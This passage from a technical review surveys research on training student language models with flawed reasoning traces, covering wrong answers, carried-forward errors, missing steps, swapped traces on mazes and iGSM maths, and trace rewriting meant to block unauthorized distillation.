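Insertion mixes steps from several problems in one trace. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found that giving each problem one complete trace from another problem can have a very different effect on models trained from scratch.

### Later tests of the two claims

The result for wrong-answer traces has the strongest support. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained students from three model families on solutions by Qwen3-4B, which attempted each of 3,000 problems 16 times and produced 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. On five maths tests, students trained on the wrong solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on the correct ones and kept 94.7% of the gain. These scores average 16 attempts per problem, so they are more reliable than Li and colleagues' AIME scores, which come from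 single attempts.

Yu and colleagues also tested students on the training problems. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of them before training, 34.6% after training on wrong solutions and 36.4% after training on correct ones. A student that had memorised the wrong answers would have scored close to zero. But each problem had more than eight wrong solutions on average, and these could reach different answers, so there was often no single wrong answer to memorise.

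The results held with a different training loss that gives unexpected tokens less influence. If the unexpected tokens in wrong solutions caused much of the harm, this loss should have helped most when students trained on those solutions. On tests of science, coding and general knowledge, it did not help the two smallest students more with wrong solutions than with others.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained two students only on problems that each had already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. The students improved about as much as they did when trained on 3,000 randomly chosen problems. New solutions to hard problems cannot explain this, and the researchers conclude that students mainly learn to organise what they already know into long, step-by-step reasoning. The result is good evidence for elicitation and supports the claim that wrong content does little harm, but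 it does not show how much structure matters, because Yu and colleagues did not damage the structure of the traces.

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) partly tested structural damage in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*. They collected correct traces from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, for the same 500,000 or so maths problems. They deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and retrained the student models on the shortened traces. Students of gpt-oss-120b lost considerably more accuracy than students of DeepSeek-R1, some of which improved on particular tests.

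The teachers' styles help explain the difference. DeepSeek-R1 proposes a new approach in 33.3% of its steps, compared with 22.5% for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-R1 also often abandons a proposal without working through it, and deleting one of these proposals removes little that later steps need. In a trace where most steps build on the previous one, deleting a step is more likely to remove a necessary result. This fits the view that broken structure does harm mainly by separating steps from the results they depend on.

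The students also picked up their teachers' habits. Qwen3-8B was more likely to follow one new idea immediately with another when trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces than when trained on gpt-oss-120b's. It also scored lower, averaging 57.4% on five maths tests compared with 62.7%. When Li, Xi and colleagues kept only the half of DeepSeek-R1's traces with the fewest changes of approach, the average rose to 59.6%. Removing the longest fifth of the traces instead lowered the average to 54.5%, so the benefit did not come from shorter traces. Every trace in these experiments reached the correct answer, so filtering by answer would not have removed the unhelpful habit.

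Researchers disagree somewhat about how much exploration a good trace should contain. Li and colleagues argued from the deletion results that students need examples of dead ends and how to recover from them. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) similarly concludes that a variety of approaches is more valuable than the details of individual steps. But Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, found that in the outputs of ten reasoning models, traces with a larger share of abandoned steps were more likely to be wrong. Students probably benefit from seeing some changes of direction, but only if the teacher follows its better ideas through.

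### Traces rewritten so that students cannot learn from them

A competitor can collect traces from a commercial reasoning model and use them to train its own model without permission. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to rewrite traces so that customers can still follow them but a student model learns little from them. The rewriting damages the traces deliberately, but the reasoning is supposed to remain correct.

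In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) made two fairly mild changes to reasoning traces. They removed self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and moved intermediate conclusions before the reasoning that supports them. People who compared the rewritten traces with the originals mostly judged the two about equally informative.

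The students did worse at every size tested. Across tests of maths, coding and science, the average score fell from 69.8% to 63.7% for a student with 32 billion parameters, and from 60.8% to 49.8% for one with 14 billion. Stating a conclusion first, as a mathematician might state a lemma before proving it, has the same drawback as shuffling, because a student that learns to write this way must produce each result before writing out the working for it.

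Ding and colleagues' main results combine both changes, so they do not show how much harm each one did. Removing self-talk may account for a good part of the harm. For the 32-billion-parameter student, the two changes together lowered scores by 3.0 points on MATH-500 and 7.3 on AIME 2024. In Li and colleagues' experiment, removing all the keyword sentences lowered scores by 2.6 and 6.7 points on the same tests. Li and colleagues called the effect minimal, while Ding and colleagues present losses of about the same size as evidence that their defence is effective. Ding and colleagues' AIME scores are more reliable, because they average 16 attempts per problem.

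Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) reported far larger losses in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrote its traces. To choose the rewriting instruction, the researchers had another model propose candidates and kept those that most reduced the accuracy of three small test students. The winning instruction was to use dense, formal and highly technical language.

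| Student | Test | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

With the rewritten traces, the students did only slightly better than with no reasoning. Yet the share of traces with the right final answer on GSM8K rose from 88.8% to 91.6%, because the rewriting model fixed some of the teacher's mistakes. Another model rated how well the rewritten steps connected at 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for the originals.

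Neither wrong content nor broken structure, as Li and colleagues use these terms, explains such a large fall. The rewritten text was less predictable to a reference model, which fits Chandra and colleagues' view that students learn best from text close to their own. More specifically, the students may have learned to imitate the technical language without being able to carry out the reasoning in it. Jiang and colleagues explain the factual errors in their student's medical reasoning in a similar way.

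This suggests a limit on what a strong student can ignore. Correct digits in other traces can outweigh a wrong digit, but when every trace describes simple arithmetic in language the student cannot use, no easier examples show it how to write the steps. Paraphrasing the rewritten traces with a simple automatic tool made the students even worse.

Two details of the experiment may have exaggerated the effect. Ma and colleagues trained the students with LoRA, a method that updates a small set of added parameters, at five times the learning rate that Li and colleagues used with LoRA. On GSM8K, they also stopped each response after 1,024 tokens and then made the student answer. A student that wrote long technical sentences might have reached this limit before finishing the calculation.

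Technical language may not be the whole explanation either. When Ma and colleagues asked the teacher to use the same kind of language from the start, students trained on its traces did almost as well as usual, though the teacher may have been too weak to write that way. The strength of the rewriting model also mattered. Llama-3.2-3B scored 30.2% on GSM8K when a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote the traces, but 8.6% when gpt-oss-120b did.

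Ma and colleagues report that stronger students lost more accuracy. In percentage points this is true of the three students in the table, but the stronger ones also had higher accuracy with the original traces. On GSM8K, all three lost between 80% and 85% of that accuracy. Two more capable students, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also did worse with rewritten traces, so already being able to solve the problems did not fully protect them.

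## Errors that stay in one place and errors that carry forward

Replacing digits at random or rewriting a finished trace introduces errors after the reasoning is complete. After a real mistake, the reasoning usually continues from the wrong result. *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (Havrilla and Iyer, 2024) was the first paper to compare the two kinds of error systematically.

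### Errors added after or during a calculation

Havrilla and Iyer wrote a program that works through a calculation and prints each new value on its own line. They fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a pretrained language model with 410 million parameters, on 20,000 of these traces per task. When trained on error-free traces, the model solved every addition problem with numbers of up to ten digits, 90.7% of multiplication problems and 97% of problems that asked for the median of a list. When trained on answers alone, it scored 97.2%, 39.6% and 30.6% on the same tasks.

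They then corrupted the traces in two ways. *Static noise* changes digits after the program has finished, so each error stays local to its line. *Dynamic noise* changes a number when the program creates it, and the program continues with the wrong number, carrying the error forward. The table shows a shortened trace for 5 + 6, with made-up errors of each kind.

| Line of the trace | Clean | Static noise | Dynamic noise |
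|---|---|---|---|
| Digit of the first number | 5 | **8** | **8** |
| Digit of the second number | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum of the digits | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| Last digit of the result | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Carry | 1 | **3** | 1 |
| Answer | 11 | 11 | 14 |

Bold marks the digits that the noise changed. The static trace has two errors, and every other line is right. The dynamic trace has only one, but it makes the sum, the last digit and the answer wrong, even though 8 + 6 = 14 is correct arithmetic.

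When every training trace contained static noise, the student still learned addition perfectly with 70% of the digits corrupt. At 90%, it learned nothing if every trace was noisy, but its accuracy stayed perfect if some traces were clean. Dynamic noise did more harm, even at lower rates. Above a rate of 0.5, accuracy collapsed on every task. Above 0.3, the student could not reliably learn how or when to halve a number, which is necessary for finding the median of a list with an even number of entries.

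The static and dynamic noise rates are not directly comparable, because one dynamic error can make many later lines wrong. Suppose a calculation produces ten numbers, each of which depends on all the earlier ones. At a dynamic rate of 0.3, an average of 77% of the numbers would be wrong, and at 0.5 it would be 90%. Static noise also ruins addition when about that share of the numbers is wrong. Real traces are not simple chains, so the true shares would be lower, but part of the extra harm from dynamic noise probably comes from there being more wrong text.

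### Whether correct steps outvote carried-forward errors

Havrilla and Iyer suggest that the student looks back at several earlier steps when it writes a new one, so a single wrong step has little influence. In their example, a model solving an equation makes a mistake in the third step but can still work out the correct fourth step from the first two. Static noise leaves many earlier steps intact, and the student can also look back at the question, which the researchers never corrupted. A dynamic error makes every line that depends on it unreliable. This hypothesis is plausible, but they did not test it by examining the student's internal workings.

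The argument that the correct digit appears more often than any wrong one explains much of the result for static noise. If a corrupted digit always differs from the original, then at a 90% corruption rate the correct digit and the nine wrong ones each appear 10% of the time. The student then has no information about which digit is correct and should fail, as it did. If the random digit can match the original, as in the earlier calculation, the correct digit still appears 19% of the time and each wrong one 9%, but the student failed to use that difference.

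Voting did not correct the errors for students trained on answers alone. When Havrilla and Iyer corrupted digits in the answers to addition problems, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share of corrupted examples and reached zero when every example was corrupted. The corruption rate within each answer made little difference, even though the correct digit was still the most likely at any rate below 90%. Traces probably help because they break addition into about 200 small cases, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry. The same ten-digit addition rarely appears twice in training, but each small case appears many times, so the correct results can accumulate.

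The same limit may explain why noisy examples in a prompt are so harmful, since a handful of examples is too few for errors to average out. GPT-4 solved 92% of addition problems after reading six clean traces. When Havrilla and Iyer added static noise to the traces, its accuracy fell steadily as more of the six were corrupted. Dynamic noise ruined its accuracy even when few of the traces were corrupted.

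On its own, the voting argument predicts serious harm from dynamic noise only if the student works out each line from the question, since most of the later lines then look wrong. A student that works out each line from the previous one would see the correct rule except where a new error enters. At an error rate of 0.3, it would see the correct rule 70% of the time, and the wrong values would be scattered. Dynamic noise should then be easier to tolerate than static noise, because at a static rate of 70% only about one sum in ten follows two intact digits. Joshi and colleagues' algorithm for finding hidden bits relies on comparing neighbouring steps in this way.

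Dynamic noise also changes which steps the program takes. A sorting program, for example, determines its next step by comparing numbers, so one wrong number can change the steps that follow. The student then has to learn the order of the steps from inconsistent examples, which is harder than ignoring a few wrong digits. Havrilla and Iyer note that dynamic noise can make traces much longer. An experimenter could separate the effect of wrong values from the effect of changed steps by carrying wrong values forward while keeping the sequence of operations fixed.

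Even static noise did more damage where the trace left out some of the work. In the median task, the student could still find and copy the middle number at high noise levels, but it miscalculated the average of two middle numbers. It therefore failed mainly on lists of even length, and its accuracy dropped to about half. The multiplication traces gave each addition as a single step with no working, and the student often got those additions wrong. A student needs more reliable examples for a step that leaves out the working for a difficult calculation than for one that copies a digit.

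### Ignoring the step instead of the error

A student can also ignore a wrong step, so that its answer no longer depends on its written reasoning. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied when this happens. They trained small transformers from scratch on two million short calculations, each with a question, one intermediate step and an answer. An example is 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then 96. The answer is 96 rather than −1 because the numbers wrap around at 97, like hours on a clock.

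The researchers randomly replaced numbers in the question at one rate and the number calculated in the intermediate step (here 18) at another. They always kept the answer to the original question, so the wrong step was a local error. A student could get the answer from the step with one operation or from the question with two. To find out which the student used, they changed the number in the step and checked whether its answer changed.

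With errors in 1% of questions and 10% of steps, the student went through three ways of answering:

- At first it relied on the step and was right about 90% of the time, the most it could achieve when one step in ten was wrong.
- Then, whenever the question and the step disagreed, it gave nearly equal probability to every possible answer. It could detect the inconsistency, but its accuracy did not improve.
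- Finally it relied on the question alone, and its accuracy rose to about 99%.

Students stopped using the step at different noise levels. Wang and colleagues tested question noise of 1%, 10%, 30% and 50%, and step noise from 0.1% to 90%. At each level of question noise, students depended on the step until step noise passed a threshold, after which their dependence fell sharply. This threshold was higher than the question noise, so students kept using the step even when the question was slightly more reliable. With 10% question noise, a student trained with 1% step noise still used the step at the end of training, while one trained with 10% step noise was still at the second stage. The timing of the changes, and sometimes the final behaviour, varied with the random seed.

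Wang and colleagues attribute this persistence to a preference for simple rules, since getting the answer from the step takes one operation and getting it from the question takes two. When they made the question harder, it took more errors in the step for students to stop using it. Larger networks may stop sooner. A five-layer transformer stopped using the step within about 10,000 training updates, while the standard three-layer one took much longer.

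These models are tiny and use a single intermediate step, but the result complicates the question of whether students copy or discard errors. A student that samples its text can write wrong steps in its reasoning about as often as its training data did and still give the right answer. A strong student that can already solve a problem without the steps has more opportunity to do this, and final-answer accuracy would not reveal it.

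### How many of the steps are wrong

In training data written by models, the number of bad steps can matter more than the number of wrong answers. *Guiding Through Complexity* (He, Yin and Peng, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 42,000 solutions to hard maths problems and varied the share with wrong answers from 0% to 100%. The model's best and worst scores on MATH differed by only 4.6 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also found that training on correct or incorrect solutions produced nearly the same average scores on general reasoning, science and coding.

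The source of the wrong solutions made a larger difference. He and colleagues reviewed 60 wrong solutions from each teacher and counted the *erroneous steps*, those that were illogical or irrelevant to the preceding steps. They did not count steps that reasoned correctly from an earlier wrong value. In the baker's trace with 4 × 6 = 26 followed by 26 − 9 = 17, only the first step would count as erroneous.

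In GPT-4o-mini's wrong solutions, 11.7% of the steps were erroneous. A student trained on these solutions, with 90% of the answers in its training data wrong, scored 44.8% on MATH. Solutions from a version of Command-R, another language model, had a similar share of wrong answers (87.7%), but 40.0% of the steps in its wrong solutions were erroneous. The student trained on them scored 32.8%. When He and colleagues added solutions to easier parts of the same problems, scores again fell as the teacher's erroneous-step rate rose, from 46.8% at a rate of 11.7% to 31.2% at 30.2% and 24.6% at 62.6%.

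In a small sample, the reference solutions averaged 13 steps. If the teachers' solutions were about as long, GPT-4o-mini made one or two new errors in each failed solution, while the worst teacher made about eight. A student can apparently learn well from solutions in which one mistake makes all the later results wrong, provided most of the later reasoning is sound. This fits the earlier estimate for dynamic noise, which introduces new errors throughout the trace as well as carrying old ones forward. Frequent new errors may do more harm than carrying old ones forward.

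The teachers also differed in style and ability, so step errors may not account for the whole gap. He et al. suggest corrupting one teacher's solutions to different degrees as a better test. Familiar style does not easily explain the results, since Llama-3-70B comes from the same family as the student. Training on its solutions, 81.8% of which were wrong, still produced a worse student than training only on GPT-4o-mini's wrong solutions. Chandra et al. used a single teacher to compare correct traces with traces flawed at every step, and also found a large loss.

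Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, directly controlled the number of wrong steps. They trained a two-layer transformer to combine pairs of facts, such as "Lima is the capital of Peru" and "Peru contains the Andes". Each trace named the connecting item, in this case Peru, before the answer. The transformer was largely unaffected when fewer than 20% of the traces had a random answer after a correct connecting item. When both the connecting item and the answer were random, corrupting 5% or 10% of the traces did much more harm.

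This experiment suggests that the damage from an error stays close to the faulty step. When only the answers were noisy, the part of the network that found the connecting item developed well, and the part that found the answer was damaged more. The experiment does not test whether errors carry forward, because the second wrong item was random instead of following from the first.

Errors that carry forward may also be harder to filter out. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) uses the term "accumulation errors" for steps that go wrong because of an earlier mistake. In one set of results on school maths problems, a model correctly identified 75% of mathematical and logical errors but only 58% of accumulation errors. However, a filter that discards whole traces only has to find the original mistake.

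### Slips, faulty logic, false premises and missing steps

Random digits imitate a kind of mistake that is not the most common in practice. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) classified by hand the errors Llama-3.3-70B made on 583 MATH problems it failed. Some problems had more than one kind of error.

| Kind of error | Failed problems |
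|---|---|
| Logic and reasoning | 230 |
| Understanding the problem | 185 |
| Arithmetic and algebra | 135 |
| Knowledge of mathematical concepts | 32 |
| Other | 52 |

Only 61 of the 135 cases in the arithmetic category were wrong numerical calculations. The most common specific error, in 77 problems, was applying a theorem whose conditions did not hold or mishandling its conclusion. In another 37 problems, the model reached the right conclusion but wrote down the wrong final answer, a local error at the end.

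Tests with larger models mostly combine several kinds of mistake. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports no clear loss when Qwen3-4B trained on data with 5%, 10% or 20% of the reasoning steps corrupted, and describes the damage as localized. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) does separate calculation errors from reasoning errors, but uses them to teach recovery. Misra and colleagues' experiment with planted errors is the closest natural-language match to dynamic noise, though those errors also followed patterns the student could learn.

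False premises appear especially easy to copy, although the evidence is thin. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) traces four errors made by a fine-tuned advice model back to its training data, which another model had written. One training answer said that international students might qualify for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, after living there for more than 12 months, but they generally do not qualify. The fine-tuned model gave a different qualifying period but repeated the false rule. A false rule like this is a systematic error, and a model with no independent knowledge of the subject has little basis for rejecting it. But the audit started from the fine-tuned model's mistakes, so it does not show how many other false claims the model did not copy. The training examples were also factual answers, not reasoning traces.

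*Mind the Gap* (2025) tests missing steps more carefully, using MetaMathQA, a large set of maths problems with worked solutions. The researchers removed steps at random but always kept the final explanation of the answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on each version for 200 updates and tested it on GSM8K after every ten. Scores fluctuated considerably, so the averages over the last ten tests are more informative than the final scores.

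| Steps removed from each solution, where possible | Average of last ten tests | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 67.6% |
| One | 64.7% | 62.8% |
| Two | 56.4% | 60.4% |
| Three | 35.7% | 39.8% |
| All except the final explanation | 16.1% | 13.7% |

Before training, the model solved 54.2% of these problems with four examples in its prompt, so training on solutions with three missing steps lowered its accuracy. The remaining steps contained no added mistakes, so the missing calculations probably caused the drop, as with shuffled traces.

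The researchers also trained a model to find and fill gaps in existing solutions. On one large dataset, filling the gaps raised a small Qwen student's average score by 3.4 points, while inserting steps at random places raised it by 0.6. The extra text therefore helped mainly when it filled a gap.

Havrilla and Iyer found a different pattern when they deleted lines from their addition traces. Accuracy was lowest, at 60%, when they deleted each line with a probability of 75%, and rose to 91% when they deleted all the working. They suggest that partial deletion makes the traces too varied for the student to recover the procedure. Their student could learn addition without any working, whereas the Llama student needed the steps for word problems. So a broken trace can be worse than none, but only when the student can learn the task without one.

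Long, repetitive traces may be less sensitive to gaps than short school maths solutions, which have less redundancy. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports that replacing the middle of a trace made the final answer easier for a model to predict, while replacing the beginning or end made it harder. It suggests that models may fill in missing middle sections themselves. Deleting a third of the steps from long traces also did little harm in Li and colleagues' experiments.

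None of these studies trains the same student on equal amounts of each kind of error, so the effects in the table below can't be used to rank the kinds of error. "Untested" means none of the studies isolates that kind of error in students of that size.

| Kind of error | Students below 1 billion parameters | Students of 1 billion parameters or more |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong digits that later steps do not use | Havrilla and Iyer: addition perfect at 70% of digits, nothing learned at 90% | Li and colleagues: modest loss at 70%, collapse at 100% |
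| Wrong intermediate step that later steps do not use | Wang and colleagues: student stops using the step above a threshold | *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*: no clear loss with up to 20% of steps corrupt |
| Carried-forward error | Havrilla and Iyer: all tasks fail at rates above 0.5 | Misra and colleagues: steady loss as more examples are corrupt, with patterned errors |
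| Faulty logic | Untested | Chandra and colleagues: 8% instead of 23% on MATH-500 when every step is flawed |
| False premise | Untested | *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*: student repeats false claims, in factual answers only |
| Misread question | Untested | Untested |
| Missing steps | Havrilla and Iyer: addition falls to 60% with three-quarters of lines deleted, 91% with all deleted | *Mind the Gap*: GSM8K falls from 69% to 36% with three steps removed |

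## Traces that belong to a different problem

Most of the flawed traces so far were attempts at the right problem. A harsher test gives each problem a complete trace from a different problem, followed by the correct final answer. The question about the baker's rolls might come with a calculation of train fares and then 15, the answer to the rolls question. Every step in a *swapped trace* can be correct for the problem it came from, but a student that relied on it here would fail. Researchers have mostly tried this on artificial tasks, where a program can check each step the student writes.

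### Search traces for mazes

*Beyond Semantics* uses mazes on a 30-by-30 grid where each cell is either open or a wall. The student reads the maze, the start and the goal, and must write a list of moves that reaches the goal without hitting a wall. The route does not have to be the shortest.

The training traces are records of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and gives each cell $n$ a score:

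$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start, and $h(n)$ is the number of moves to the goal if there were no walls. A cell 5 moves from the start, with the goal 3 columns across and 4 rows up, scores 5 + 7 = 12. The algorithm repeatedly *closes* the cell with the lowest score and adds its open neighbours to the list. Once it closes the goal, it follows its records back to the start to get the route. Each entry in the trace records one addition or closure, with the cell's coordinates and two costs.

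A program checks a student's trace by replaying the search. It rejects the trace if, for example, a new cell is a wall, a closed cell was never on the list, or the search leads to a different route from the one in the student's answer.

The researchers trained students of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. For the swapped version, they shuffled the traces among the mazes and left the answers in place. They tested the students on five types of maze. The Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first types, named after the algorithms that generate them, have only one route between any two cells. The other two types, caves and grids with scattered walls, can have many. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved.

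| Training mazes | Traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Scattered walls | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Scattered walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

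On mazes like those in training, accuracy with swapped traces was similar to or higher than with correct ones. The largest gain was on caves, which were in neither set of training mazes. When the researchers repeated the scattered-walls runs from a different random start, the scores on caves were 66.3% with correct traces and 87.8% with swapped ones.

The students trained on swapped traces wrote no valid traces. Most of their traces failed by closing a cell that was not on the list, often because the search began somewhere other than the start. Most of the rest failed because the search ran into a wall. These students had copied the flaw completely, learning to write out a search of some other maze before solving the one they were given, but it did not affect their answers.

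The students with correct traces may have done worse partly because they had the harder task of writing a search that fitted the maze, and many failed to finish it. Across the five test sets, the Wilson student with correct traces produced malformed text in 36% of its traces, compared with 10% for the one with swapped traces. Some responses reached the 32,000-token limit without a solution.

In a later experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, the researchers swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three-quarters. With all of them swapped, it rose again to match or exceed the accuracy with correct traces. *Beyond Semantics* concludes that it matters more for traces to be consistent than to be correct. But a mixture also requires the student to learn two ways of answering, one that uses the trace and one that ignores it, with fewer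 examples of each. Wang and colleagues' tiny models went through a similar stage, when they could detect an unreliable step but could not yet answer without it. Real training sets are usually mixtures, so the lower accuracy with partial swaps may matter more in practice than the result with every trace swapped.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes did not repair the traces. It raised the accuracy of the Wilson student trained on swapped traces from 83.3% to 99.5%, but that student still produced no valid traces. The scattered-walls student trained on correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on its own type of maze, while the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

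### School maths with a dependency graph

Puduppully and colleagues tested swapped traces on iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems that other researchers have used to study corrected mistakes. In one example, each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. The problem also gives the number of walruses in an estuary, which is irrelevant.

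| Quantity | Depends on | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | Nothing | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | Ilea per manatee | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Manatees per marsh | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | Ilea and salivary glands per manatee | 21 + 18 = 16 |
| Organs per marsh | Manatees per marsh, organs per manatee | 21 × 16 = 14 |

The sums look wrong because the numbers wrap around at 23, so 39 becomes 16. The *dependency graph* has an arrow from each quantity to every other quantity that depends on it. The checking program compares each step with this graph. The problem's difficulty is the number of operations it takes, which is five.

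The students had 124 million parameters and trained from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. Overall, the student with swapped traces solved 82% of new problems in that range, but nearly half of those problems took four operations or fewer. The next table gives the percentage solved at each level and includes two students whose traces began with scrambled text.

| Operations | Correct traces | First 10% scrambled | First 30% scrambled | Swapped traces | No traces |
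|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 94.4 |
| 9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 72.9 |
| 11 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 29.7 | 48.9 |
| 15 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 74.9 | 19.9 | 24.7 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 83.9 | 43.5 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 60.1 | 27.8 | 17.4 | 17.7 |

With swapped traces, accuracy fell steadily as problems became longer. For problems with 20 or more operations, it was close to the score for always answering zero. Choosing swapped traces with the same number of operations as the problem made almost no difference.

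The swapped-trace student wrote nearly the same three lines about canned peas, canned broth and chicken wings before answering two problems, one about a shark's bones and the other about lizards in a zoo enclosure. Both answers were right. The lines contained no information about either problem, so the student must have worked out the answers from the questions alone.

The scrambled traces are different because they still contain useful numbers. Puduppully and colleagues mixed the tokens from the first sentences of each trace into one unreadable block and left the rest intact. The students learned to write such a block, so none of their traces passed the checker. Yet at every length, the student with 10% scrambled performed as well as the one with correct traces.

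In one solution, the student with 30% of sentences scrambled uses the value 13 in its first readable sentence. The value is correct, but the problem does not state it, and the student had written it only in the scrambled block. In another solution, the student takes 5 from the block when it needed 19, and carries the error through to its answer. The early steps of a problem are probably easy enough to do without written working, as long as the student records the results somewhere. When more of each trace was scrambled, the benefit disappeared. With at least three-quarters of the sentences scrambled, students did worse than with no traces, and on the longer problems they usually failed to stop writing.

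### Why the two tasks disagree

Swapped traces helped students with unfamiliar mazes but not with longer maths problems. Puduppully and colleagues suggest this is because the two tests get harder in different ways. The unfamiliar mazes have a different layout on a grid of the same size, whereas a longer maths problem has more steps, each of which needs the result of an earlier one.

A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of dependent steps before it has to write out an intermediate result. Unlike a correct trace, a swapped trace gives the model no stored results to continue from, which would explain why accuracy falls as the number of operations grows.

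The form of the answer probably matters too. The answer to a maze is a route of many moves, and the student can use the moves it has already written to choose the next one, so the answer is itself a kind of trace. A maths student with a swapped trace has to produce a single number at once.

The maze experiments test length, but only for correct traces. After training on searches of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, the student solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range and 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Testing a student trained on swapped traces on the same mazes would show whether the disagreement is about length.

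### What students learn without any traces

In the maths experiments, the student with no traces did at least as well as the one with swapped traces at every length. The 82% therefore reflects what a student can learn from questions and answers alone, minus a small loss from learning to write irrelevant text.

The Wilson mazes are an exception, because the student with no traces solved only 10% of them and the one with swapped traces solved 83%. Search traces contain a lot of text about which cells are adjacent, which may have taught the students how the grid works. The extra tokens may also have helped directly. Puduppully and colleagues cite earlier work in which meaningless filler tokens helped models with tasks whose parts can be solved in parallel.

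*Beyond Semantics* also reports that the advantage disappeared in a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B-Base, fine-tuned on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the search written in English sentences.

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Answers only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
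| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with those from small models, and note that training on swapped traces greatly improved on the untrained model. But training on answers alone produced nearly all of that improvement, and slightly or considerably more on four of the five types. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five types, including the unfamiliar ones. The researchers suggest that Qwen may already have been able to solve mazes and needed only to learn the answer format.

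In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) made a similar comparison for questions about a written passage. Each trace first classifies the question, for example as one about events that happened during the same period, and then copies the fact that answers it. To make the incorrect traces, they chose a wrong category and a wrong fact but kept the right answer.

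| Questions | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (overlapping events) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI (short stories) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
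| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

The results are inconsistent. Correct traces beat incorrect ones in four of the seven rows, and training on answers alone beat both in three. Many of these questions need only a fact or two from the passage, so a written trace adds little, whether or not it is correct. The largest student, also the closest to a strong pretrained model, did slightly worse with incorrect traces.

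Bhambri and colleagues also scored the students' traces. On CoTemp QA, the small Llama student scored 74% for choosing the right fact after training on wrong facts, and 79% after training on right ones. Taken at face value, these scores mean the student trained on wrong facts discarded most of the errors even in its written reasoning. On bAbI, students trained on wrong facts scored zero, as they would if they had copied the errors. On MARCO, they scored higher than students trained on right facts, which is hard to explain and makes the measure less convincing.

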